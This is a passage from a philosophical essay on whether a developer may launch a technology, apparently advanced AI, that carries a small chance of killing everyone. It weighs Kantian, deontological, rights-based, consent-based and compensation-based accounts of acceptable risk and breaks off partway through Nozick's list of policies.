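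Two well-known cases about a runaway trolley that will kill five people illustrate the contrast. In Footbridge, someone stops the trolley by pushing a heavy man into its path. In Bystander, someone diverts it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. Kleingeld's *Kantian Solution to the Trolley Problem* uses the idea of using someone merely as a means to explain the moral difference. The heavy man's body stops the trolley, while the person on the side track contributes nothing to the rescue. The launch resembles Bystander in this respect.

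Several other accounts of treating someone merely as a means depend on whether the affected person could consent, rather than starting from whether that person is used. These accounts give different results for a launch that the developer announces openly.

| Account | Someone is a mere means if | The open launch |
|---|---|---|
| Derek Parfit's reading of Kant | She could not rationally consent to the treatment | Depends on her prospects and on how far others' gains give her reason to agree |
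| Christine Korsgaard | The nature of the act makes her consent impossible, as deception does | Does not make her a mere means |
| Onora O'Neill and Thomas Hill | She could not agree to the agent's maxim | Probably makes her a mere means if the motive is profit, perhaps not if it is rescue |
| Kleingeld | The agent uses her without making her actual consent a condition, as a matter of principle | Does not make her a mere means |

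Kleingeld objects to each of the rivals. Parfit's reading would allow someone to push the heavy man against his will, because the man could rationally agree to die for five others. But Kant never suggests that possible agreement excuses killing or theft. Under Korsgaard's test, a surgeon could kill a healthy man for his organs, because an extreme altruist could have consented to that operation. O'Neill and Hill's test is too broad. A man who refuses on principle to help anyone, and so lets a swimmer drown, acts on a maxim the swimmer cannot accept, but he does not use the swimmer.

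Her own account has trouble with theft. Kant counts attacks on people's property as using them merely as means, yet a thief who takes a bag from an unlocked car need not think about its owner at all. Perhaps taking a person's property is enough to count as using that person. Even so, the bag is useful to the thief, while the lives the developer risks are of no use to the launch. The case against the developer therefore has to rest on the other half of Kant's formula, the requirement to treat people as ends.

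Kant distinguishes using people merely as means from failing to treat them as ends. In two of his four examples the agent uses a person merely as a means, and in the other two he only fails to promote humanity as an end. *Blind Spots*, a paper on wrongs that involve no such use, also notes that an act can affect a person without using her. Suppose two developers each plan a launch that carries a 2 per cent risk. One has spent years reducing the risk and would stop to run another test if it looked useful. The other could halve the risk with a month's work but doesn't want to lose a month's revenue. Neither uses the public, but the second treats other people's lives as worth less than a month's revenue, and so fails to treat them as ends even if the launch goes well.

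### Intended and merely foreseen risk

Some people who impose risks can achieve their aims only by exposing others to danger. Hughes compares a factory whose operators know that its pollution endangers people's health with a medical researcher who releases an extremely low dose of a toxin into the water supply to study its effect on disease rates. The researcher intends the risk because, although she may hope to show that the dose is harmless, her study requires people to drink the water. The factory's operators merely foresee the risk, since they would produce the same goods if the smoke blew harmlessly out to sea.

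The distinction extends the doctrine of double effect, which holds that harm someone intends, as an end or as a means, is harder to justify than harm she foresees as a side effect. The standard example compares a bomber who kills civilians to spread terror with one who attacks a munitions factory knowing that civilians nearby will die. Hughes uses both of Kant's formulas to defend extending the doctrine to risk. On his account, we use someone merely as a means when we pursue our purposes by treating her in a way she could not rationally consent to. He argues that people with projects cannot rationally consent to being killed, and can accept serious injury only for the sake of a clear and important duty. The researcher uses the threat of such harm as a means. Her maxim also treats other people's exposure to danger as good, so willing it as a universal law would mean endorsing plans that treat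 danger to herself as good. The factory manager's maxim does not have this implication.

The step from harm to risk is the weakest part of the argument. Even if nobody can rationally agree to be killed, people reasonably accept small chances of death every day, sometimes because the danger itself is useful, as when a volunteer lets doctors infect her in a vaccine trial. Hughes could answer that the trial serves a great good, since his version of the doctrine allows a very great good to justify intended harm. But then the argument condemns intended risks only when they are serious and their purpose is not important enough to justify them.

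An ordinary launch is like the factory. It would be more like the researcher's study if the developer released an untested system to learn from the damage it did, or if she threatened to launch unless governments met her demands. Such a threat would work only by putting people in danger. Nuclear deterrence raises the same difficulty on a comparable scale, since a threat to destroy a city works by endangering its residents.

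Hughes writes about dangerous work, but his conclusions bear on whether a developer could pay people to accept a risk. He imagines a courier who drives up a mountain in a storm to bring a couple some truffles, for 50 per cent more than the usual fee. She has no other reason to take that route, so the danger is her means of earning the premium. A courier taking supplies to a clinic might want the same premium only as fair terms for a drive she makes to help patients. Hughes thinks it is normally wrong to offer the truffle job, unless the worker needs the money for something as important as survival. If he is right, the developer in version two could not make the risk acceptable simply by paying the 7.2 billion people who gain nothing. His view is more plausible for a 2 per cent chance of death than for small risks. It is hard to accept for small risks because refusing to let a competent adult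 earn a bonus for a slightly dangerous drive also shows little respect for her as someone with purposes of her own.

### Dignity and price when every act is risky

The second developer went wrong by weighing lives against revenue. Yet people who drive, build or make toast also impose some risk on others for material benefits, and a Kantian who ranks persons strictly above things must explain why this is permissible. Bjorndahl, London and Zollman (2017), in *Kantian Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, argue that Kantians have neglected this problem. Their paper leaves aside tragic cases, in which respect for one person competes with respect for another, and concentrates on whether to accept some risk to dignity for a material benefit.

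Suppose we describe each act by two numbers, the probability r that it kills someone and its material benefit m. On a strict ranking, the act with the lower r is always better, and m matters only when two acts have exactly the same r. If going to the shops has a two-in-a-billion chance of killing someone and staying at home has a one-in-a-billion chance, one must stay at home, however badly one needs the shopping. Because every act carries some risk and exact ties almost never occur, m almost never affects which act is better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* calls such a ranking implausibly fanatical, since it requires people to minimise the chance of wrongdoing no matter what they must give up.

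Relaxing the ranking leads to the opposite trouble. Suppose a benefit of $10 is enough to justify a one-in-a-million risk of killing someone. If risks count in proportion to their probability, and money adds up without limit, a benefit of $10 million is enough to justify a certain death. The person then has a price. The Kantian therefore cannot accept all four of these statements:

1. No amount of material benefit is worth a person's life.
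2. Some material benefits justify some risk to a person's life.
3. A risk counts in proportion to its probability.
4. Material benefits can add up to any value, however large.

Bjorndahl, London and Zollman propose a notion of morally insignificant risk, meant to let people pursue material benefits without abandoning core Kantian commitments. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, groups their proposal with others that ignore sufficiently small chances of violating a duty. In the simplest such rule, any r below some limit counts as zero. Staying at home and going to the shops then rank equally, and the need for food can decide between them. A 2 per cent chance of killing everyone does not count as zero, so no profit could justify it. Such a rule keeps the first two statements and rejects the third.

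One could instead give up the fourth. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a model in which the value of saving lives can never exceed 100, however many one saves, while killing an innocent person counts as −1,000. One may then run up to a 10 per cent risk of killing someone to save enough others, but may never do something certain to kill an innocent person. A ceiling on the value of material benefits, like the one in Charles Jones's model of growth, would work the same way. A Kantian would want the ceiling low enough that wealth could justify only very small risks, but the idea of dignity does not determine how low that is.

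### What ignoring small risks costs

Anyone who counts risks below some limit as zero must also choose the limit, and small risks add up. Lee-Stronach, in *Morality, Uncertainty*, imagines a society that takes a permissible risk every week until the total chance of doing something forbidden is well above the limit. If the limit were one in 10,000, about 6,900 launches, each with a risk of extinction just below it, would give humanity an even chance of extinction, though each launch would be permissible. He proves that this inconsistency between single acts and a series of them affects every absolute prohibition that depends only on the risky act, and not on its alternatives, if it permits some risks and forbids others that fall short of certainty. He thinks prohibitions that depend on a comparison with the alternatives can avoid it.

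*Absolutist AI* (2023) objects that rules which count a small enough risk of death as zero take no account of how many people would die. If a small chance of death has to fall either on one person or on a billion people together, we should obviously choose the one. But if a one-in-a-million risk counts as zero, it counts as zero both for a car journey and for a launch with an expected death toll of 8,000. A Kantian could lower the limit as the number of potential victims rises. She would then have to say how much more a billion people matter than one, which is awkward if she believes that a person has no equivalent. The rules are also extreme above the limit, where people must choose the smallest risk whatever the other consequences. A developer who could reduce a 2 per cent risk to 1.99 per cent only by ruining the world economy would have to do it.

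A more basic doubt is whether r measures the right thing. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that someone who recklessly endangers another person may have failed to treat her as an end even if, by luck, no harm follows. On that view, the choice itself is either disrespectful or not, whatever happens afterwards. Suppose a man points a revolver at a sleeping woman and pulls the trigger for fun. He shows contempt for her even if the chance of it going off is one in a billion, though a neighbour's toaster may be just as dangerous to her. Making toast is innocent partly because the risk is small, but also because someone who cares about his neighbour can do it. This view fits Kant's concern with maxims better than a numerical limit does, but it gives less help to a developer who wants to know how safe a technology must be.

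### What respect rules out

Respect for persons forbids a launch with a 2 per cent risk if its only benefit is money, however large the sum. It also forbids cutting useful safety work to protect revenue, even when the launch would otherwise be defensible. Kant's own version of the prohibition is absolute, so no benefit could justify using people's exposure as a means without their consent, as the researcher does with the water supply. Hughes would allow an exception for a very great good.

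A launch is harder to judge when its benefit is longer lives rather than money. If success would give everyone 60 years instead of 40, there are persons on both sides, so ranking persons above things doesn't settle whether to launch. This is closer to the tragic cases that Bjorndahl, London and Zollman set aside. A developer who launches openly to help the dying, after taking every useful precaution, neither uses the public as a tool nor trades lives for money. Many developers would have mixed motives, and a Kantian would then need to know whether the developer would still launch, with the same care, if there were no profit in it. Even a clear answer would not set the highest acceptable risk, because neither of Kant's formulas gives a number to compare with the consequentialist's cut-offs for p.

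## Rights against being put at risk, and how small a risk must be

People's rights might instead set the limit on acceptable risk. Nearly everyone who believes in rights agrees that a person has a right not to be killed, but philosophers disagree about whether she also has a right not to be exposed to a chance of death. If she has no such right, a developer whose launch happens to kill nobody has violated nobody's rights, however reckless the launch was. But if people have a right against every risk, the man with the toaster acts against his neighbour's right whenever he uses it, because it could start a fire.

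### A right against harm or a right against danger

The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson imagined turning on her stove and accidentally causing her neighbour's death. According to Zimmerman (2006), in *Risk, Rights, and Restitution*, she claimed that turning on the stove was permissible but that she ought not to have caused the death. On this view, the neighbour seems to have a right against being killed rather than against a remote chance of it. In a later book, Thomson tentatively put forward the "risk thesis", that people have a right against every risk of harm others impose on them.

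A right that protects people only from the harm itself is little help to someone deciding what to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives Frank Jackson's example of a doctor treating a minor skin complaint. Drug A will relieve it but not cure it. Of drugs B and C, one will cure it completely and the other will kill the patient, and she can't tell which. Judged by results, drug A is certain to be the wrong choice, because either B or C would cure him, yet she should plainly prescribe it. If she prescribed B and the patient recovered, she would still have wronged him, and a right not to be killed cannot explain why, because he survived.

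David McCarthy, in *Rights, Explanation, and Risks* (1997), accepts the risk thesis, that people have a right not to have risks of harm imposed on them, and avoids absurd results by denying that the right is absolute. Thomson distinguishes infringing a right, which may be justified, from violating it, which is not. By that distinction, the man whose toaster puts his neighbour at risk infringes the neighbour's right but does not violate it. The best objection is that this view makes ordinary activities seem to need an excuse. For Steigleder, whose account also protects the people who impose risks, a careful driver needs no excuse. Also, because everyone constantly infringes this right, it gives a developer little guidance until someone explains what justifies infringing it.

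Stephen Perry denied, at least at first, that a risk is itself a harm. Suppose a toxin in a factory makes ill only the quarter of workers who have a certain trait. Exposure was certain to make those workers ill and never endangered the rest. The figure of 25 per cent describes the group and reflects our ignorance about its members. Perry nevertheless thought that people have a secondary interest in not having their lives and health endangered, and that this interest supports a secondary right. But if exposure does nothing to a worker who lacks the trait, it is hard to see how it infringes that worker's right.

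John Oberdiek proposes autonomy as the missing interest. He compares risks to hidden traps, which reduce a person's safe options even if she never learns the traps are there. If all the red cars of some model explode in use, a buyer has lost the option of safely driving a red one. Steigleder objects that the worker without the trait has lost no safe option, and points out that roadworks close off parts of a pavement without violating anyone's rights, provided the holes are visible and there is a safe way round. Traps are objectionable because they are dangerous, not because they close off options. Oberdiek's account fits the launch case especially poorly, since a failed launch would leave no one a safe option and a successful one would remove none.

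Steigleder bases the right on what people can reasonably know. Neither the employer nor the workers can tell who has the trait, so everyone must treat each worker as being in danger. Someone with a duty not to harm those workers may not endanger them without good reason. This seems the best of the five accounts, because it explains why the doctor wrongs even the lucky patient. But under this account, whether someone may impose a risk depends mostly on what counts as a good reason.

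### Which risks need a special justification

Steigleder explains that phrase by dividing risks into two classes. F-risks, or risks to freedom, are those where a general ban would restrict the people acting too much. Some could cause only moderate or fully repairable damage, as when someone drinks coffee over a borrowed book they can afford to replace. Others could kill people, but only a few, and the agent can control them well enough to be confident that no harm will result. He counts careful driving among these, though he admits that the example is controversial. Everyone may take F-risks with proper precautions.

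All other risks are W-risks, or risks to well-being, and nobody may impose them without a special reason. Any risk that could kill a great many people belongs in this class, even if it looks controllable. Steigleder accepts three kinds of reason:

- The people affected give informed and voluntary agreement.
- The risk protects more important rights, for example in an emergency where a small risk to some gives a very good chance of saving others.
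- The risk is an unavoidable part of a social practice that protects everyone's rights better than they would otherwise be protected, as the risk of convicting an innocent person is part of having criminal courts.

The developer in the launch case has nobody's agreement. Version two also fails the test of social practice, because Steigleder does not allow people to endanger one group merely to improve another's opportunities. Version one fails that test too, even though everybody stands to gain, because he requires society to act as an insurer for the unlucky, and no society would be left to do so after a failed launch. On his account, both versions are therefore wrong unless the developer can show that the launch is an emergency rescue.

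Steigleder's treatment of driving is less convincing. With enough careful drivers, some will kill a pedestrian. Each of those drivers can say only that he was "sufficiently certain" he wouldn't, and Steigleder does not say how certain a driver must be.

### How much risk an absolute duty allows

The same gap appears in absolutism, the view that some acts are wrong whatever good they would do. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe held that it is always wrong knowingly to punish someone for a crime he did not commit. This rule applies to a judge who knows the defendant is innocent, but it does not settle how sure of his guilt a jury must be before convicting him. Similarly, a duty never to kill does not settle how much risk of killing someone is permissible. Huemer (2010) sets out the possible answers in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*.

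An absolutist could forbid any act with any chance of breaking the duty, but then no court could convict anyone and nobody could drive a friend to the airport. Or she could forbid only acts that are certain to break it. Hardly anything is certain, so the duty would almost never apply, and a developer could launch a technology with a 99 per cent chance of killing everyone if the benefits were large enough.

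The remaining option is a risk threshold, a probability of harm below which the duty does not apply. If the threshold is 1 per cent, an act with a higher chance of killing an innocent person is wrong whatever its benefits, but the benefits may justify an act with a lower chance. An obvious objection is that 1 per cent seems no better justified than 0.5 or 2 per cent.

Tarsney, in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, tries to derive a threshold instead of choosing one. (Deontologists hold that some acts are wrong even when they would have the best results.) He imagines having a ticket to a game but vaguely remembering that he promised to help a friend paint her house at that time. For an absolutist, keeping a promise ranks above any amount of enjoyment, and breaking one ranks below it. If the chance that he promised is at least one half, painting is at least as likely as the game to reach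 every level of that ranking, and more likely to reach some. No attitude to risk could then justify going to the game. Below one half, this argument no longer rules the game out. This threshold is very lax. Tarsney concedes that a judge should not ignore a 49 per cent chance that the defendant is innocent, and he treats one half as a minimum standard to which an absolutist may add stricter ones.

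### The adding-up problem

Frank Jackson and Michael Smith raise a more technical objection in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006). In their example, two skiers on different slopes are each about to set off an avalanche that will kill a different group of ten people. You can save each group only by shooting the skier who endangers it. You believe that you may kill a deliberate attacker but must never kill someone who is a danger through no fault of his own. You think it very likely, but not certain, that each skier is acting deliberately.

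Suppose the threshold is 1 per cent and each skier has an independent 0.6 per cent chance of being innocent. You may shoot either one. But the probability that at least one of them is innocent is

1 − (1 − 0.006)² ≈ 1.2 per cent,

which is over the limit. So you may shoot one skier and you may shoot the other, but you may not shoot both. A deontologist could insist on judging each shot separately. Jackson and Smith then suppose that a single bullet would have to go through both skiers. That makes one act with a 1.2 per cent risk, and it is hard to believe that the number of bullets matters.

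Another reply is that the first shot uses up most of an allowance of risk, so the second is permissible only if the first never happens. Huemer answers with the example of a court that convicts only when the chance of innocence is below 0.001 per cent, a thousandth of the 1 per cent threshold. After about 1,000 convictions at that level, the chance that the court has punished an innocent person passes 1 per cent, and it would have to stop convicting. If each juror has a personal allowance instead, a defendant's fate could depend on how many trials the jurors have already sat through.

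Tarsney prefers to judge each choice separately and to count shooting both skiers with one bullet as two choices, so long as you could have shot either alone. He admits the odd result that if you can only shoot both together, you may not shoot, and twenty people die. He also shows how hard it is for any absolutist to avoid such results, using an argument whose steps are each small and hard to reject. Suppose someone may run a 1 per cent risk of killing an innocent person to save ten others. Presumably she may do so 1,000 times in her life, with different people each time, although she will then almost certainly kill somebody. It shouldn't matter if she takes all the risks at once by pressing one button, if the risks are linked so that exactly ten innocent people will die, or if she learns their names. But then she may knowingly kill ten innocent people to save 10,000, which absolutists deny.

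### A separate limit for each person

Aboodi, Borer and Enoch defend thresholds in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty, a reply to Jackson and Smith* (2008). They argue that the problem disappears if the duty is based on what each individual is entitled to object to. Each skier can object only to the 0.6 per cent chance that *he* is innocent and will be killed. Neither chance exceeds the limit, so you may shoot both, whether with one bullet or two.

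This answers the case of the skiers, but it doesn't help if the same person faces several risks in turn. Huemer's main objection is that the rule also favours spreading risk over more people. In his example, the limit is 10 per cent, and a soldier can end a just war in either of two ways, each of which saves many more lives than it takes. He could shoot one man who has a 10.1 per cent chance of being an innocent civilian, or he could have a computer pick one of ten cities at random and destroy it, killing a million civilians. Each civilian in the ten cities faces a risk of only 10 per cent, so the rule forbids shooting the man but permits destroying the city.

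In the launch case, it makes no difference whether the limit applies to each person or to the whole act, because everyone would die together. If p is 0.6 per cent, each person's risk and the chance that anybody dies are both 0.6 per cent. Since a fixed limit does not depend on how many people would die, both versions of the 1 per cent rule let the developer go ahead if the benefits are good enough, even though the expected death toll is 48 million.

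As one remedy, *Absolutist AI* proposes ignoring small *expected* wrongs instead of small probabilities. Suppose anything under 0.01 expected killings counts as zero. With one potential victim, the probability of killing them would have to be below 1 per cent. With 8 billion, the probability of killing them all would have to be below about one in 800 billion. This takes account of numbers, but it would also rule out a dam with a one-in-a-million chance of drowning 100,000 people, unless leaving it unbuilt were about as dangerous. The proposal lets the cut-off vary with the context, which could permit the dam, but then the context rather than the absolute duty determines how much risk is acceptable.

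### Letting a large enough good outweigh the duty

Moderate deontologists hold that a large enough benefit can justify killing. On one such view, a person may kill an innocent person only to save at least 1,000 others. Huemer recommends the moderate position because it handles risk straightforwardly. If the duty not to kill has weight W when an act is certain to break it, the duty has weight p × W when the act has probability p of breaking it. There is no probability threshold, and two equally small risks count for twice as much as one.

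To carry this over to the launch case, let k be the extra weight of killing, so that taking one year of life counts as much as giving k years. Version one offers everyone 20 extra years with probability 1 − p, and takes 40 years from everyone with probability p. It is then permissible if

(1 − p) × 20 > k × p × 40,

or when p is below 1/(1 + 2k). With k = 1 this is the consequentialist cut-off of one third. The table also includes the more generous assumption that those who gain live 1,400 years.

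| Extra weight of killing (k) | Version one, 60 years | Version two, 60 years | Version one, 1,400 years | Version two, 1,400 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 4.8% | 97% | 77% |
| 10 | 4.8% | 0.5% | 77% | 25% |
| 1,000 | 0.05% | 0.005% | 3.3% | 0.3% |

A moderate deontologist is far more cautious than a consequentialist who makes the same assumptions, but both accept higher risks when the benefits are larger. Even if killing counts 1,000 times as heavily, a 2 per cent risk of killing everyone becomes acceptable when success would give everyone 1,400 years of life. Someone who finds that shocking can choose a larger weight, k, but a large enough benefit will outweigh any finite k unless the value of benefits has an upper limit.

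A very large k has its own problem, because it can forbid an action that would make everyone much safer. The asteroid, for example, has an even chance of ending human life, and the device that would stop it has a 2 per cent chance of killing everyone. If k is 1,000, the weighted risk from the device is 0.02 × 1,000 = 20, against a gain of about 0.5, so nobody may use it. The device is permissible only if k is below about 25, or if the duty weighs less when the people at risk are also the ones who gain. The second option seems better, and it would favour version one of the launch over version two by more than the table shows.

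### The paralysis argument

Moderates and absolutists both give extra weight to harms that a person causes. In the paralysis argument, Mogensen and MacAskill combine that extra weight with the enormous unforeseeable effects of everyday acts.

Suppose a woman drives to the supermarket for milk and slightly delays the traffic. A few milliseconds can affect which sperm fertilises an egg, so a small delay to enough people will probably change who is born. Some of those new people will kill someone while driving. If she had stayed home, other people would have been born instead, and some of them would have killed different people on the road. Over the centuries, her trip may cause thousands of deaths and prevent about as many.

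For a consequentialist, these effects roughly cancel out in expectation. But suppose that the trip causes 1,000 deaths and prevents 1,000, and that causing a death counts ten times as much as preventing one. The total is then 1,000 − 10,000 = −9,000, and the benefit of a pint of milk is too small to outweigh that. If the woman sits still at home, people who might have lived will also die, but she will only have *allowed* those deaths, which most deontologists think is less bad. She should therefore do as little as possible for the rest of her life. Mogensen and MacAskill compare her choice to shaking a box of enchanted dice for a dollar, when a low roll will save a life and a high one will kill somebody, which most deontologists would refuse to do.

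The authors don't recommend paralysis. They think the conclusion is absurd and ask which of the assumptions behind it a deontologist should give up.

She could say that effects nobody can foresee do not matter morally. But we can foresee in a general way that some deaths will follow from the trip, so she would have to mean that the probability of any particular death is too low to count. This is again a risk threshold, and it ignores how many people might die.

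The shopper could also say that the later drivers are responsible for their own accidents. Mogensen and MacAskill answer that someone who sells weapons to a murderous dictator shares responsibility for the killings, even if a competitor would otherwise have made the sale. The example only partly fits the shopper's case, because the arms dealer knows what his customer will do, while she knows nothing about drivers who will be born in 2100.

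A better reply is that the trip makes nobody's prospects worse. It is as likely to prevent any particular person's death as to cause it, so nobody has grounds to object. Mogensen and MacAskill respond with an ambulance whose software would run over a pedestrian whenever that saved a larger number of patients on board. Such ambulances might make everyone in the town safer, since anyone may need one, but Mogensen and MacAskill think it would still be wrong for the town to use them. Intuitions about this case probably differ. Those who would accept the ambulance can use this reply to escape paralysis and to explain why everyone may use the device against the asteroid.

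*Deontology, the paralysis argument and altruistic longtermism*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that for moral purposes we cause an outcome only if we make it more likely. As far as anyone can tell, the shopper does not make any particular accident more likely. This view fits the way people usually assign blame, but it may allow too much. If the dice could kill or save anyone in the world with equal probability, rolling them would not lower any particular person's chance of survival either. Neither of the last two replies would help the developer in version two, because her launch makes death more likely for 7.2 billion people who have nothing to gain from it.

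Mogensen and MacAskill think the most promising way to avoid the argument's conclusion is to act for the sake of the distant future. The argument assumes that the foreseeable benefits of an act are small and near, like the milk, while its unforeseeable harms are vast. Work to prevent human extinction is an exception, because its hoped-for benefits are just as vast. But only such work is exempt, so a deontologist who accepts this solution must devote nearly her whole life to it. Few will want to do that, and those who do would have to judge a launch largely by its effect on humanity's long-term prospects, as many consequentialists already do.

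## Consent, and what might stand in for it

Steigleder accepts three reasons for imposing a serious risk. The simplest is that the people exposed have agreed to it. Consent can make the difference between an assault and an operation, or between a theft and a loan. If everyone at risk had agreed to the launch, most objections based on rights would disappear. But the developer has not asked anyone, and it is not obvious how she could.

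### What medicine asks for

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, a patient gives valid consent if she can make the decision, understands the important facts and decides voluntarily. Without her consent, doctors may not carry out a substantial procedure, even if they recommend it, other people would benefit and she agreed to it last week. She also consents to a treatment under a particular description, so consent to an examination is not consent to an operation.

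These conditions are hard to meet. People who join drug trials often expect too much from them because they think the purpose is to treat them rather than to learn about the drug. But missing information does not invalidate consent if nobody could have obtained it. For example, a volunteer can consent to an early trial of a drug whose side effects are still unknown. So people could in principle consent to a launch even if nobody knew p, provided the developer admitted this.

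One reason for requiring consent is that patients usually know their own interests best. This does not explain why doctors may not force a blood transfusion on a Jehovah's Witness who will die without it. Respect for his authority over his own life explains that case better. But it explains less well why doctors may not force a safe operation on a patient who refuses it because he has misunderstood a simple fact. It seems that a refusal can bind doctors even when the patient knows too little to give valid consent.

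Neither medicine nor public policy requires individual consent for everything. Doctors treat unconscious patients in an emergency, and hardly anyone thinks each citizen must agree to a new traffic rule, though such a rule may affect more lives than most medical treatments do.

### A veto for everyone

Sven Ove Hansson doubts that engineers can use the medical model of informed consent. As Häggström reports the argument, if everyone affected by a project has a veto, a single refusal stops it, which in effect bans projects that affect many people. If some people have no veto, others can expose them to the risk against their will. Hansson would not call that informed consent, because it "leaves individuals without the right to opt out".

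Suppose a dam would endanger a town of 10,000 people, and each of them, deciding independently, has a 99.9 per cent chance of agreeing to it. The probability that they all agree is 0.999^10,000, or about one in 22,000. With 8 billion people, unanimity is practically impossible. Residents who don't mind the dam also have a reason to refuse, because they can demand money in exchange for their consent.

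Giving everyone a veto would not even keep people safe. If one person vetoed using the device against the asteroid, everyone would face a 50% chance of extinction. The veto applies only to acts, so people who would die without the device could not veto doing nothing.

Hansson also objects that asking for consent presents people with a finished proposal, when they may want a say in what the options are. This matters for the launch because a year of research might halve the risk, and people who can only say yes or no to a launch today cannot ask for a safer one next year.

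### What people would agree to

Doctors who treat an unconscious accident victim sometimes say that they presume his consent. Critics call this a fiction, since he has agreed to nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia suggests that the phrase is better read as meaning that he would have agreed if he had been able to decide. Doctors can reasonably believe this if most people would want the treatment and nothing suggests that he is different.

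Philosophers call this hypothetical consent, and it can help justify ordinary risks. Charles Fried suggested that people would agree to let one another impose normal risks of death, because each gains the same freedom in return. Robert Nozick (1974), in *Anarchy, State and Utopia*, replied that the exchange is not fair to everyone. A child who dies in a road accident, for example, never had the benefit of driving.

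The launch is a poor candidate for hypothetical consent because the developer could announce her plan and wait for an answer, which is impossible with the accident victim. In version two she could not assume that people would say yes, because the launch would leave 7.2 billion of them worse off. In version one, with p at 2 per cent, the average person could expect 58.8 years instead of 40, so many people would have good reason to agree.

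But a person can have a reason to agree without having agreed. Hayenhjelm, in *Compensation as Moral Repair and as Moral Justification for Risks*, imagines a voter who has read only one candidate's policies and, for now, prefers that candidate. No one else may cast her vote on the basis of that preference, because she is entitled to judge when she knows enough to choose.

Hypothetical consent also adds little justification of its own. Showing that informed and reasonable people would accept a risk requires showing that they would have good reasons to accept it. Those reasons, rather than the imagined agreement, then justify imposing the risk.

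### Putting it to a vote

Häggström accepts that individual informed consent does not suit projects on this scale, but he thinks AI companies still need collective consent, given democratically. Part of his argument applies even if AI causes no catastrophe, because successful AI would probably still disrupt every part of the labour market and transform society. In his view, legitimate consent would require elections in which AI risk was a central issue and voters were well informed about it, and in 2025 he saw neither condition met.

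Democracies already use votes to decide whether to accept many risks that individuals cannot escape, such as those that come with a speed limit. A citizen who opposes a higher limit has had a vote, and can try to restore the old limit at the next election. But even a national referendum in the United States on whether to launch would leave out almost everyone at risk, because Americans are only about 4 per cent of the world's population. And if the launch failed, no later vote could reverse the harm.

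Voting can also exclude the people with the most to lose. Suppose people vote only on their own life expectancy. In version one, with p at 2 per cent, anyone with fewer than 58.8 years left gains from the launch. Most adults are in that group and would easily win the vote. The losers would mostly be children, who cannot vote. In version two the launch would be defeated, because nine people in ten lose. But if nine in ten gained instead, they could vote to endanger the remaining tenth with no benefit to them. A decision can therefore have public authority without treating the minority fairly.

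### What the public thinks of superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, published the Statement on Superintelligence. The signatories called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and kept under control, and until it has "strong public buy-in". Among the signatories, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025), were the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* reported more than 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates.

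The demand for public support is a demand for something like collective consent. It would apply even to a system that every scientist thought safe. But the signatories did not specify how much support would be enough, or in which countries.

Zvi's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* reports that the institute's own polling found 64 per cent agreement with the call and 5 per cent support for the status quo. According to a comment on plex's post *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025), the 64 per cent felt that superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe, and the status quo was described as "fast, unregulated development". That description would attract few people, and the pollster was campaigning for a ban. Respondents may also differ on what counts as proven safe, with one accepting a one-in-a-million risk and another accepting none. Still, the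 gap between 64 and 5 is probably too large for the wording alone to explain. The result is decent evidence that people do not consent to an unrestricted race, but it does not show what risk they would accept in return for longer lives.

*25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a survey of 3,008 registered American voters, conducted between 29 May and 3 June 2026. Of these, 27 per cent said that AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6 per cent named AI as one of their top two issues. A quarter of those surveyed thought extinction likely and did not put AI in their top two. The title's claim that these voters don't care goes too far, because someone can fear extinction and still put wages and healthcare first, especially if she doubts that her vote will affect AI. But the 6 per cent figure suggests that an American election centred on AI risk,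 as Häggström wants, was still a distant prospect that summer.

Asking people about AI may prompt them to think of extinction. The Existential Risk Observatory avoids this by asking them to list three events that could cause human extinction within 100 years, without mentioning AI. It counts people who list AI, robots or computers as aware of the danger. Those who list none of these may know too little about the danger to give informed consent.

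If the medical rule about refusals applies here, developers cannot dismiss public opposition as uninformed, and they could not rely on equally uninformed support if opinion changed. But the rule may be weaker here, because a patient who refuses treatment usually decides only for himself, while people who block a launch also deny its benefits to others.

### Using the product

An AI company might argue that its customers consent by using its products. A patient who holds out her arm for a blood test consents without speaking, because everyone understands the gesture. And according to the Stanford Encyclopedia, most sellers have no legal duty to disclose every relevant fact or check that the buyer has understood. Someone who uses a chatbot after reading a warning that it makes mistakes has probably accepted the risk of a wrong answer.

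Someone who subscribes to an AI system for help with a letter has not accepted a chance of extinction. As she would understand it, she agreed only to the help. Her subscription may help to pay for a more dangerous system, but paying for something is different from agreeing to die of it. A patient can avoid the needle by refusing a blood test, but she could not escape this danger by cancelling, because a launch that went wrong would also kill people who had never used a computer. Using a product can therefore signal consent only to risks that people avoid by not using it.

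### Paying the victims

A developer who cannot get people's agreement might offer them money instead. Nozick pictures a person's rights as a boundary around her. He asks why anyone should ban an act that crosses the boundary if the person who does it compensates the victim. He also asks why we should not ban every crossing the victim has not agreed to in advance. He considers compensation full if it leaves her no worse off than she would have been without the act.

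One of his reasons for banning some crossings is that paying afterwards sets an unfair price. Suppose a factory would pay up to $1,000 for permission to make noise one night, and its neighbour would accept $200. If they bargained, they would probably settle somewhere in between. If the factory can make the noise first and compensate the neighbour later, it pays $200 and keeps the whole $800 gain.

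Another reason is fear. A man who hears that someone got $2,000 for a broken arm may think the money was worth it. But if a stranger tells him, "I may break your arm next month, and if I do I'll pay you $2,000", he will spend the month in dread. Even if attackers paid their victims for this dread, nobody would pay everyone who was frightened but never attacked. Nozick also recognises that some injuries may be impossible to compensate.

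Yet he doesn't want to ban every crossing without prior consent. Sometimes nobody can know who the victim will be, and sometimes asking everyone would cost more than the act is worth. He would allow some such acts with compensation if their benefits are great and they do not spread fear, though he admits that he has no precise rule. For risky acts he lists three possible policies:

1. Ban the act and punish anyone who does it, even if it turns out to harm nobody.
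2. Allow it if the people actually harmed receive compensation.
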